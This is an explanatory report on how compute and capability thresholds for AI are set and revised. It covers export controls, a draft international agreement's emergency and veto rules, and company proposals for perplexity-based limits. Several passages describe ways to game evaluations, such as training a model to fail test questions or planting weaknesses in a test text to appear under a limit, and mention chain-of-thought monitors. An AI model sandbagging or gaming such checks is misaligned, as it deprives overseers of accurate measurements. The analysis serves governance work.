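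In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a licence, without first changing the general limits. In July it said it would grant the licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. That December, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20.

A rule of January 2026 set numerical limits for this policy. The 2023 limits still determined which chips needed a licence, but the bureau would now judge applications case by case, instead of presuming refusal, for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The conditions include independent testing in the United States and a cap on the volume sold to China. The H200 qualifies, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second. The government thus opened the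 way for sales of chips with more than three times the threshold TPP of 4,800 without changing the threshold itself.

The government can also use export controls without a numerical threshold. In June 2026 the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models after concerns about cyber capabilities that Bertuzzi also mentions. Anthropic restored them on 1 July, less than three weeks later.

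### The 2023 executive order and California's SB 53

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required developers to report to the government on models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. These thresholds were interim, and the order directed the Commerce Department to set its own technical conditions and update them regularly.

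In September 2024, the department proposed a reporting rule that kept the 10^26 figure, but it never finalized the rule. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it. Grok-3, the first model to exceed 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate, came out the following month, so no publicly released model is known to have crossed the main threshold while the order was in force.

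In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which would have controlled exports of the weights (the learned parameters) of models above the same threshold of 10^26 training operations. It exempted models less capable than the best model with publicly available weights, so its scope would have narrowed automatically as open models improved. In May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework.

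California's legislature set a threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. The count includes later fine-tuning as well as the original training run. Developers of models above the threshold must publish information about their safety practices and report serious incidents, and those with yearly revenue above $500 million have further duties.

SB 53 requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update these definitions, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider scientific developments, thresholds in other laws, and whether developers can tell in advance if a rule will apply to them. It can only advise, so the legislature has to pass a new law to change the compute threshold. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency set the threshold from 2027, but Governor Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

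In California, the department must state publicly each year whether the figure still makes sense, but it has no delegated power to change it, so the report may not lead to a change. The European Commission does have delegated power to change the EU's figure of 10^25. Because it has no timetable for doing so, it can leave the figure in place without publicly stating whether it still makes sense.

The Bureau of Industry and Security had no timetable either, but it had a clear reason to act in 2023 because it wanted to keep powerful chips out of China and Nvidia was openly selling the A800 there. The Commission, by contrast, has had to choose between two aims that call for opposite changes. The bureau's freedom to act also made its policy less stable, because a new administration could change course on the H20 and then the H200 without asking Congress. Other governments that had planned around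 the American limits had no vote on these decisions.

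## Draft international AI agreements and their rules for changing thresholds

Changing a compute threshold in an international agreement requires a procedure that rival states will accept, whereas a government agency can change a domestic threshold without asking other countries. Several groups of researchers have proposed such procedures. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a full agreement of 15 articles, with commentary on each. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which argues for halting the development of superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No state has adopted this draft or any of the other groups' proposals.

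### The limits in the November 2025 draft

The draft has four main numerical limits. Three apply to training runs, and the fourth applies to groups of chips and is measured against the speed of Nvidia's H100.

| Subject | Limit | Rule above the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Training a model | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a finished model | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Any training run | 10^22 FLOP | Report, approval and monitoring |
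| Connected or co-located chips | 16 H100-equivalents | Declared and monitored site |

The ban begins at a tenth of the training compute that triggers extra duties under the EU's AI Act. People could still use models trained before the agreement, including those above the ban's threshold. The 10^23 limit on modifications exists for these models. Many have public weights, so governments cannot stop people from running them, but they could stop large modifications.

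The draft also requires developers to count either the actual operations or the equivalent number of 16-bit operations, whichever is higher, so they cannot lower the count by switching to shorter numbers. The Wassenaar limit on computers excludes operations on shorter numbers.

MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains why the agreement caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP. The authors would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can measure a model's capabilities until after training, which may be too late. Nobody knows how much compute it would take to train a superintelligence either, so they set the ceiling slightly below the compute used for some near-frontier models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-R1, which used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP. A run at the ceiling would cost about a million dollars. The authors call their choice a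 gamble that this is not enough compute to train a superintelligence with the methods available when the agreement begins.

The agreement was expected to take effect one or two years after it was drafted. If efficiency triples each year, a run at the ceiling after two years would produce what 9 × 10^24 FLOP would have produced at the time of drafting. If efficiency instead grows twentyfold each year, which is the institute's higher estimate, the two-year gain is 400-fold. Negotiators would therefore have to choose the figures again before signing, and the paper presents the current ones only as best guesses.

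The draft ties its lower limits to the size of the chip clusters it leaves unmonitored. Sixteen H100 chips would need about a week to perform 10^22 operations and two years to perform 10^24. A hobbyist is therefore unlikely to exceed the lower threshold by accident, and reaching the banned level on an undeclared cluster would take impractically long.

### Who could change the numbers

Article III of the draft creates two bodies. The Executive Council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, decides by consensus. The Coalition Technical Body coordinates monitoring. Its Director-General, whom the Council appoints for four years and can recall, proposes changes to technical definitions and safeguards.

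The text is unclear about what happens to an ordinary proposal. Article III says that the technical body "proposes" changes and that Council members can veto its decisions. Article XIV says that the technical body "may change" definitions, subject to the Council's veto. If Article III's wording governs, the body only advises, and nothing changes until both governments agree. If Article XIV's governs, the body decides, and a new threshold takes effect unless the United States or China objects. Neither article sets a deadline for a veto or requires a member to give reasons.

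The emergency procedure is more specific. The Director-General can immediately change the training thresholds, the size of chip clusters that need monitoring, or the boundaries of restricted research if "inaction poses a security risk". The change lasts 30 days. After that it needs the Council's approval, which either member can refuse. None of the treaties examined so far gives the head of a technical body this much power over a central limit, even for a month. The closest precedent is provisional control under the 1961 drug convention, but a commission of governments imposes that control.

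Scher and colleagues wanted the technical body to act quickly without binding the United States and China, the two leading AI powers, to decisions they reject. They argue that an agreement is more flexible with fewer decision-makers, and that these two countries would have an outsized say anyway. Their commentary compares the Council to the board that oversees nuclear safeguards. But that board usually decides by majority, so the Council is more like the two-party commissions of the American–Soviet arms treaties.

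The Council could admit more members, but each would bring another veto. If every member independently had a 90 per cent chance of accepting a given change, two members would both accept it 81 per cent of the time, and five would all accept it 59 per cent of the time.

### Evidence for a change

Under Article XIII, the technical body may require tests of models that developers have trained within the limits. Its officials run these tests, at its facilities or at monitored computing sites, and use the results to judge whether the thresholds still make sense. They can compare models trained with different amounts of compute to see what capabilities a given amount now produces. They can also check for progress that involves no training, such as a new prompting method that makes an old model perform much better.

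This would give the technical body better evidence than the OPCW's Scientific Advisory Board had on the Novichoks, because developers must report every training run above 10^22 FLOP in advance and hand over the training code and data for inspection. The main gap is undeclared research. If a laboratory secretly finds a more efficient method, the technical body will not learn of it until tests detect it in a declared model or an intelligence service reports it.

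The parties have unequal access to the evidence. Article X requires the technical body to pass all its compliance information, unfiltered, to the United States and China. Other parties may learn which tests took place and may receive a summary. The Director-General can release more if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

### An emergency cut and a veto on day 31

Suppose tests reveal a new training method that produces the same capability with a fifth of the compute. The Director-General divides the thresholds by five the same day to restore the original limits on capability. The ban now begins at 2 × 10^23 FLOP and monitoring at 2 × 10^21 FLOP.

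The cluster limit also has to fall, because the new method lets 16 chips match an old run of 10^24 FLOP in 146 days instead of 730. Keeping the time at 730 days would mean monitoring any group of more than three chips. But the draft gives states 120 days to find and consolidate their clusters when the agreement begins, and chip transfers require 14 days' notice. Governments could not do much of this work in a month, and some would wait to see whether the change lasted. The emergency power therefore suits training thresholds better than hardware limits, because training thresholds take effect as soon as developers stop a run.

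If only one of China and the United States approves the cuts on day 31, the old thresholds return, as they would under most of the treaties described earlier.

Other clauses limit the damage if a cut to the threshold is blocked. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing, and either can refuse. These runs may also use only techniques on an approved list, and any Council member can veto additions to it. The state that wanted the cut can therefore still stop every large run that uses the new method, in any party's territory. Until the states agree on a threshold, the stricter government in effect decides which runs above 10^22 FLOP can proceed.

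There is no such protection below 10^22 FLOP, because developers need no approval and inspectors do not check their methods. After the fivefold gain, a run just under this threshold yields what 5 × 10^22 FLOP used to. Efficiency would have to improve a hundredfold before an unmonitored run could match what the original ceiling of 10^24 FLOP yielded at the start. If the research restrictions failed completely and the Council stayed deadlocked, this would take about four years at a threefold yearly gain and two years at a tenfold one. The gap between the two thresholds is therefore a safety margin against deadlock, though the paper does not describe it that way.

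Article I also prohibits developing superintelligence by any means, whatever the amount of compute. This prohibition resembles the general-purpose criterion for chemical weapons but is harder to apply. A chemist can establish that a substance is toxic, but no inspector could safely test whether an AI could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which is how the draft defines superintelligence. The draft presumes a prohibited aim only when someone exceeds its limits without authorisation, so a government would struggle to use Article I against a run that stayed within them.

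The emergency clause leaves three further points open:

- A member might try to veto the cut on the first day. Article III gives each member a veto over the technical body's decisions and does not expressly exclude emergency changes. MIRI's *Summary*, a short account from May 2026, describes these changes as lasting "up to thirty days", which does not settle the matter.
- The Director-General might issue the same cut again on day 31. Nothing in the clause forbids this. The Council could dismiss a Director-General who did so, but if dismissal also needs consensus, the member that supports the cut could prevent it.
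- The clause covers "changes", so a Director-General could in principle raise a threshold, for example by arguing that a country urgently needed a stronger model for defence.

Negotiators could resolve each of these by adding a sentence to the agreement. They could limit the power to tightening thresholds, suspend the veto for 30 days, and forbid using the power again without new evidence. They could also reverse the default, so that an emergency cut stayed in force until both members agreed to lift it. Reversing the default would give the Director-General much more power, and neither government would accept it easily.

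### The uncertain status of the research restrictions

The draft restricts research as well as training, because better methods would otherwise steadily weaken the ceiling. Article VIII covers research that would greatly improve general-purpose models or reduce the compute they require, training methods that evade monitoring, and better AI chips. The technical body sorts this work into controlled research, which governments monitor, and banned research.

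The technical body can propose changes to the definitions in a general list of articles (IV, V, VI, VII, IX and X). The list omits Article VIII, which covers restricted research, but the emergency clause expressly includes the boundaries of that research. Read literally, the draft would let the Director-General ban a line of research for 30 days, but the technical body would have no ordinary procedure for making the ban permanent or lifting an older one.

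Article III's list leaves out Article VIII, probably because of a drafting error. Article VIII itself allows the technical body to modify its categories "in accordance with the process described in Article III", and the commentary on Article XIII assumes that the body can do so. A government that disliked a change could still use the omission to argue that the change required an amendment. American senators had a similar dispute over whether the 1997 missile defence agreements merely clarified a treaty or amended it.

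Winning that argument would gain it little under this draft, because an amendment also needs only the Council's consensus. The main difference is that the Council must first send the proposed amendment to all parties with an explanation. The omission could matter more for other countries. Each party has some influence over the research boundaries through its representative in the division that sets them, but no comparable role in setting the training thresholds.

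The boundaries would also be hard to draw. The authors have acknowledged in public discussion that they do not yet have good answers about the details of Article VIII. A threshold is clear to everyone affected even if it changes by a factor of five, but a researcher would find it much harder to know whether a new optimisation method counts as a significant advance towards superintelligence.

### The earlier draft with a larger Council

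An earlier version of the text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The draft has the same training limits and 30-day emergency power, but distributes authority differently. Its 15-member Executive Council consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten members that the parties elect to two-year terms.

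| | Book-website draft | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Council | 15 members | United States and China at first |
| Keeping an emergency change after 30 days | Majority, if 24 hours of talks bring no consensus | Consensus |
| Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP | Allowed if the agency does not respond within 30 days or extend its review | Barred until American and Chinese inspectors approve |
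| Exceptions for particular uses | Two-thirds of the Council | Technical body, subject to veto |
| Amendments | Every party, or no rejection within 90 days of a Council recommendation | Consensus of the Council |

The day-31 scenario ends differently under these rules. If all 15 members vote, eight can keep the lower thresholds in force even if the United States or China opposes them. The quorum is ten, so if only ten members are present and all of them vote, six votes would be enough. The general list of changeable definitions includes Article VIII, which supports the view that the article's later omission was a mistake.

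Amending the main text is much harder than changing a threshold. Under Article XIV of *If Anyone Builds It*, any party may propose an amendment, but at least a third of the parties must support considering it, and every party must accept it. If the Council recommends the proposal, it counts as approved unless a party rejects it within 90 days. A single state can therefore block an amendment, though not a new training threshold. States would have good reason to argue over which procedure applied to a proposal, as they might under the test-ban treaty.

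Moving the thresholds out of the main text could also change who controls them. Both versions suggest that a real agreement might put such details elsewhere. The book-website draft lets the Conference, in which every party has a vote, revise annexes on the Council's recommendation. If negotiators moved the thresholds to an annex without adjusting this rule, the Conference, which might meet only once a year, could claim the final decision on changing them.

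The book-website draft gives more power to the ten elected members, which together have twice as many votes as the five permanent ones. It also strengthens the Director-General, who needs to persuade only a majority that an emergency cut should stay. The United States and China would have to accept that other countries could restrict their most important technology against their will. No leading military power faced that under the ozone and drug treaties.

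The November draft removes that obstacle but gives no vote to governments outside its Council. The Council can amend any article, including those on governance and withdrawal, and its amendments bind all parties without ratification. Other governments may only recommend changes and attend a review conference every three years. A state that withdraws must give 12 months' notice and give up or disable its larger chip clusters and chipmaking equipment. States that do not join would have difficulty buying AI chips.

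Scher and colleagues defend this concentration of power by arguing that it reflects who leads in AI, and they let negotiators decide which other states join the Council. Even the two founding members might find the amendment rule difficult to adopt, because after the dispute over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, American senators would probably object to an agreement that two governments' representatives could amend by themselves.

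### Conditions for relaxing the limits

The halt is meant to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous, which the paper says could take decades. The paper suggests several conditions for ending it. Researchers working on alignment (making AI systems reliably act as people intend) would need a record of solving such problems over several years, and experts would have to agree that their methods worked for superintelligence. Governments would need strong controls on misuse and on the spread of dangerous systems. An internationally monitored project would then cautiously develop more capable AI. Leaders might also require progress on unemployment and the concentration of power.

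None of these conditions appears in the articles. Legally, raising the ceiling would take the same steps as lowering it. The technical body would propose the change, and both Council members would have to agree. The United States and China could raise the ceiling even if none of the conditions had been met, and either could refuse even if all of them had. A negotiated text could at least require the technical body to report on each condition before the Council votes, as Congress required presidents to do before raising the limit on computer exports.

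The commentary presents consensus as a protection against short-term pressure to weaken the agreement, and it does let any party block an increase in the ceiling. But a single party can also prevent the others from lowering the ceiling when training becomes more efficient. The argument for consensus therefore depends on how well the research restrictions work. If they stop most progress in training methods, the parties will seldom need to lower the ceiling, and a veto does little harm. If they do not, each vetoed reduction weakens the agreement a little further.

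Exceptions relax the rules in a more limited way. The technical body may authorise activities such as safety evaluations, medical technology and self-driving vehicles, even if they involve runs above 10^24 FLOP, provided the Director-General considers them safe. Either Council member can veto an exception. Exceptions let the parties learn from a few supervised projects before changing the ceiling for everyone, but they also create an incentive to describe general-purpose models as medical or scientific tools.

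### Other ways to keep a ceiling current

Andrea Miotti and a co-author drafted a treaty whose main provision is a global ban on developing AI systems above an agreed amount of compute. It would also commit states to negotiate over an agency to enforce the ban. In the post *an international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, the co-author invited others to strengthen the text and describe the compute limits in more detail. States might accept a cap more easily if the agency came later, but until it existed they would have no obvious neutral body to tell them the cap was out of date.

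*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of controls on chips that would prevent training above a compute ceiling. An expert panel would meet regularly to revise the ceiling, using a broad set of capability tests. If a model reached a given level of performance with less compute than the previous best, the panel could lower the ceiling.

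A simple version of this rule multiplies the old ceiling by the ratio of new to old compute. Suppose that the ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, a figure that Al Ramiah and colleagues mention as common in regulatory proposals, and that a certain test score once required 5 × 10^24 FLOP. If a new model achieves the same score with 2 × 10^24, the new ceiling is

10^25 × (2 × 10^24) / (5 × 10^24) = 4 × 10^24 FLOP.

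The tests are imprecise, so the authors recommend a substantial safety margin. For example, dividing by a further factor of two would give 2 × 10^24.

Al Ramiah and colleagues would not use the tests to trigger a pause directly, because tests for known dangers can miss unknown ones. Recalibration is a more modest task, since the tests only have to show that two models are about equally capable. The panel learns of an efficiency gain only after someone has trained and tested a model that uses it, so the ceiling always lags somewhat. They leave open which tests to use. They cite the European Commission's delegated power as an example of quick revision, but do not settle whether their panel would decide or only advise.

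Chips could also enforce the rules. *Part III* of a report series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes an AI chip with an additional processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. The processor could give other governments proof of how the owner was using the chip, or block a prohibited computation, such as training above a ceiling without passing safety checks.

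They expect countries to continually renegotiate which chips must carry the mechanism. A state with its own chip factories could start making chips without it, so a formal vote would not bind that state for long. The international body would follow technical progress and could tighten or loosen the limits on clusters without the mechanism, depending on how well oversight worked and how dangerous the models on those clusters proved to be.

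The chips would accept new rules only if all participating states, or a large share of them, had signed the update cryptographically. This would prevent a government from suddenly dropping its restrictions, which it could do under an ordinary treaty. But in the day-31 scenario, a state that withheld its signature would keep the old ceiling in place on every chip in the system.

Aarne and Petrie identify a more serious danger. A state might secretly find a way to bypass the restrictions on its own chips, then refuse to sign any change to the rules, escaping limits that still bound everyone else. They suggest that this risk alone could make such an agreement unacceptable to major powers. Requiring only a large majority of signatures would prevent any single state from blocking an update, but a powerful state might then have to accept rules it had opposed.

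For this reason and others, they think an agreement that uses chips only to verify compliance would probably be more stable. A state could leave it more easily, but others would notice and could respond at once. In their model, a state chooses between staying in the agreement and leaving first to race for a dominant position.

A simplified calculation shows how this works. Let a state value the current balance of power at 1, winning the race at 1.5, and losing or a catastrophe at 0. If leaving first gives it a 75 per cent chance of winning and the race has a probability c of ending in catastrophe, leaving is worth

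(1 − c) × 0.75 × 1.5 = 1.125 × (1 − c).

Staying is worth 1, so the state should stay if c is above about 11 per cent. Aarne and Petrie similarly report that 10 per cent could be enough. Both calculations assume that the agreement avoids the major risks while it lasts. If an outdated ceiling leaves a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe inside the agreement, staying is worth only 0.9, and c must exceed 20 per cent. Failing to update the limits would therefore weaken the reason to stay.

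The proposals also differ over the purpose of the limits. Aarne and Petrie argue that better algorithms usually help the developers with the most compute as well, so those developers stay ahead and can use their models to build defences against weaker models. Governments could then focus on the most advanced models and drop fixed limits on capability. Scher and colleagues think that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, favour the attacker too strongly for this approach to work, and that a misaligned superintelligence would leave no chance to recover.

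### Objections to the low ceiling

Critics of the November draft say its numbers are too strict. One calculated that 16 H100 chips would take almost 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, which used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, and suggested allowing unmonitored clusters of about 64 chips. The drafters replied that they had based the cluster size on their ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, which is 500 times lower than those runs. They want to keep new models below the existing frontier because they do not know how far above it the danger begins. The two sides therefore disagree about how much safety margin to leave, and the Article XIII tests could narrow that disagreement only gradually.

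Others object that the restrictions would slow AI safety research. Some of these critics also favour international control, but would let developers build more capable models, provided they could control them, and use them for safety research. They add that a halt lasting decades gives governments many chances to withdraw, and report that similar arrangements often broke down in their war games. Defenders of the draft answer that the technical body could approve more compute for a particular safety project. They also doubt that early human-level systems would be trustworthy enough for this work, and consider relying on them too dangerous.

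The opposite objection is that 10^24 FLOP may be too high. If someone could train a superintelligence with only 10^20 FLOP, about two hours' work for 16 H100 chips, governments could not realistically enforce a ceiling low enough to prevent it. The authors concede that such progress would defeat their approach. They also warn that once models can automate much of AI research, the agreement would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones. When they drafted the text in August 2025, they judged that existing models were not obviously capable of this. If that judgement proved wrong, revising the threshold would not fix the problem, because the draft's limits apply only to training.

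## Limits stated as capabilities, and who would measure them

An agreement could limit what AI models can do instead of how much compute developers use to train them. A capability threshold is a level of measured ability above which a rule applies. The parties would have to keep revising the tests, but they would not have to lower the threshold as algorithmic efficiency rises, because a model that reaches it is covered whether its training took 10^25 FLOP or 10^23.

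A test becomes less useful once models answer nearly everything correctly. In a simple statistical model of testing, the share of tasks that an AI system solves depends on the gap between its ability, θ, and the difficulty of the tasks, b:

share solved = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)).

When a system's ability equals the difficulty of the tasks, it solves half of them, and one more unit of ability raises the share to 73 per cent. When its ability is four units above the difficulty, one more unit raises the share only from 98.2 to 99.3 per cent, a gain so small that a few badly written questions could hide it.

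Test questions can also leak into the training data, which lets a model repeat the answers from memory and get a score that overstates its ability. Companies usually want high scores, but a developer subject to a legal limit wants a score just below it. The developer could understate the model's ability by training it to fail the kinds of question on the test, or by leaving out tools that customers will later use.

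Replacing a test can change the limit even if the number in the agreement stays the same. Suppose a rule bans models that solve more than 80 per cent of the tasks. In the formula above, making the tasks one unit harder raises the permitted ability by one unit, so whoever chooses the test in effect sets the limit.

### OpenAI's proposal

In November 2026, two essays from OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits of this kind. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), the company's chief scientist, argued for a shared measure of progress called perplexity and published OpenAI's own figures. Eight days later, Sam Altman, the chief executive, and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, set out two principles in *People must remain in control of the future*. They wrote that there should be evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and that developers should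 have to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold.

Pachocki suggested "common limits, based on perplexity and other measurements". Developers would not cross the first limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His example was a successor to today's chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misconduct. If the companies could not agree that they had reached the milestone, the limit would stay in place and keep holding capabilities down, as long as they kept their promises. If they could not agree on how to update a compute ceiling, capabilities could still rise as efficiency improved.

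The companies would still need someone to judge the measurements and the milestone. The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that neither essay provides for outside checks. In *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on the second essay, Downes (2026) dismissed the proposal as a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

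### What perplexity measures

During pre-training, a language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Perplexity measures how well it predicts text it has not seen. For a text of N tokens, it is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token:

perplexity = exp(−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N),

where each p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.8 and 0.4. Their product is 0.04, and the negative logarithm of 0.04 is 3.22. Dividing by four gives 0.80, and the exponential of 0.80 is about 2.2. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 2.2 equally likely tokens.

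Researchers usually report the figure before taking the exponential (0.80 in this example) and call it log-perplexity or loss. A lower loss means better prediction, so a limit on capability would set a loss that developers may not go below.

According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities between 0.70 and 0.68, but says he does not know what they will be. A limit at 0.70 would therefore be a precaution that does not correspond to any known danger.

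The companies might not have long to agree on it. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take almost three years at the earlier rate and about five months at the later one.

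A developer can track loss during pre-training and stop at the limit, whereas most other capability tests need a finished model. Loss also reflects improvements in training methods, which a compute count misses. A METR employee made this point in a personal comment quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), calling perplexity a better basis for pacing than compute alone.

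### A common unit and a secret text

Companies split text into tokens differently, which changes the loss even when the predictions are equally good. Suppose a second model divides the text in the example into five tokens instead of four and gives the whole text the same probability, 0.04. Its loss is 3.22 / 5 = 0.64. A limit of 0.70 would prohibit the second model but allow the first, whose loss is 0.80.

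Using bits per byte as a common unit removes this difference. Bits per byte is the negative base-2 logarithm of the whole text's probability, divided by the text's size in bytes. If the text is 16 bytes long, both models score 4.64 / 16 = 0.29.

Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, pointed out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. A token limit that ignored this difference would make Anthropic look closer to the limit than it was. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that the adjustment was easy. The adjustment probably is easy, but the example shows how a unit of measurement could favour the company that chooses it.

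The companies would also have to measure loss on the same text. OpenAI uses internal code that it has kept out of training, and Anthropic uses its own codebase. Reporting the results in bits per byte cannot make them comparable, because one company's code may be easier to predict.

The common text would have to be secret, because copies of a public text would end up in training data and a model could predict it from memory. Secrecy would also make it harder for developers to raise the loss on purpose. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, observe that a model could be extremely capable without ever using the letter Z. Such a model would do very badly on any text that contained the letter, because the loss has no upper bound. If a model gave one token in every hundred a probability of one in a billion, those tokens would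 add about 0.2 to its average loss. A model with a loss of 0.65 on the other tokens would then score about 0.85 and appear to comply comfortably with a minimum loss of 0.70.

A developer who knew the test text could plant a weakness like this where it would barely affect ordinary use. The testers would therefore need new text regularly, preferably written after the developer had finished collecting training data.

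### Anthropic's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and welcomed the idea of shared measures, but argued that loss has serious drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports that the curve runs from Claude 1 to the latest internal models and that only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's.

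Kaplan's main objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which developers reward a model for good outputs. He compared loss with the Anthropic Epoch Capabilities Index (AECI), the company's internal version of an index that combines many tests. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pre-training loss | AECI score |
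|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A minimum loss of 0.89 would have prohibited GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Similarly, Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Kaplan also objects that developers can change the loss by rearranging their training or the format of the test. And if an agreement limited only pre-training, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks may be more dangerous. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that companies could use a pause to find better ways to train, then make a large jump as soon as the limit was lifted.

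The figures support Kaplan's claim that loss is an incomplete measure, but they come mostly from a period in which OpenAI's pre-training hardly improved. Don't Worry About the Vase points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, had similar losses, and that pre-training began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A limit on loss would therefore restrict OpenAI more now than it would have in 2024. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that most AI laws assumed progress would come from larger pre-training runs. A limit on loss could likewise lose its effect if developers change methods again.

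The two companies' positions are closer than this exchange might suggest. Larsen and colleagues report that, in his essay, Pachocki acknowledged the difficulty of comparing companies and the omission of progress outside pre-training. Pachocki wanted to combine perplexity with other measurements, and Kaplan proposed combining measures of overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. According to The Rupture Brief, Pachocki has since told *MIT Technology Review* that the companies "must establish a stopping point".

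Larsen and colleagues think a temporary limit on perplexity would be good, but not as good as other ways of slowing development. One alternative is to cap the compute that companies use to improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, tried to define which work would count. They want a definition that still slows progress if companies relabel what they do, so they would rather include some harmless work than miss work that matters. A compute cap avoids having to choose a test, but someone would have to keep a list of controlled activities current.

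### Thresholds that companies set for themselves

AI companies already use capability thresholds in their safety policies. Each company writes its thresholds, decides whether its models have reached them, and can revise the consequences. Anthropic, for example, dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. A statement organised by the Center for AI Safety criticised the decision in November.

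One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that greatly speeds up AI research. It applies if the company observes or expects such an acceleration. The company publishes risk reports on the subject, and METR has reviewed two of them. METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion. Among other problems, the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and imprecise questions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that much of the evidence was not public.

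In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. It was less certain in a private version of the report, where its central estimate was just below 2, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

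METR published that review on 5 November with a larger study of its own. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised by a factor of 1.3 or 3. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

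METR's estimate from the AECI was 1.9, but other reasonable analyses of the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers reduced the estimate to 1.4. If a rule took effect at a factor of 2, whether it applied could therefore depend on the choice of analysis.

Outsiders cannot check all of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers go faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions and say where it had relied on the removed evidence.

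Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ajeya Cotra of METR thought Anthropic had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed from current ones. The company could therefore accept that the threshold applied without saying that its August judgement had been wrong. The timing suggests that outside scrutiny may have helped, but Anthropic still decided what the evidence meant and what to do about it.

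### Indices that combine many tests

A combined index reduces dependence on any one test. The Epoch Capabilities Index, from Epoch AI, estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, using the kind of formula given at the start of this section. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, an explanation of the method, notes that a model does not have to take every test. Epoch can therefore add harder tests as models master the old ones, without starting a new scale.

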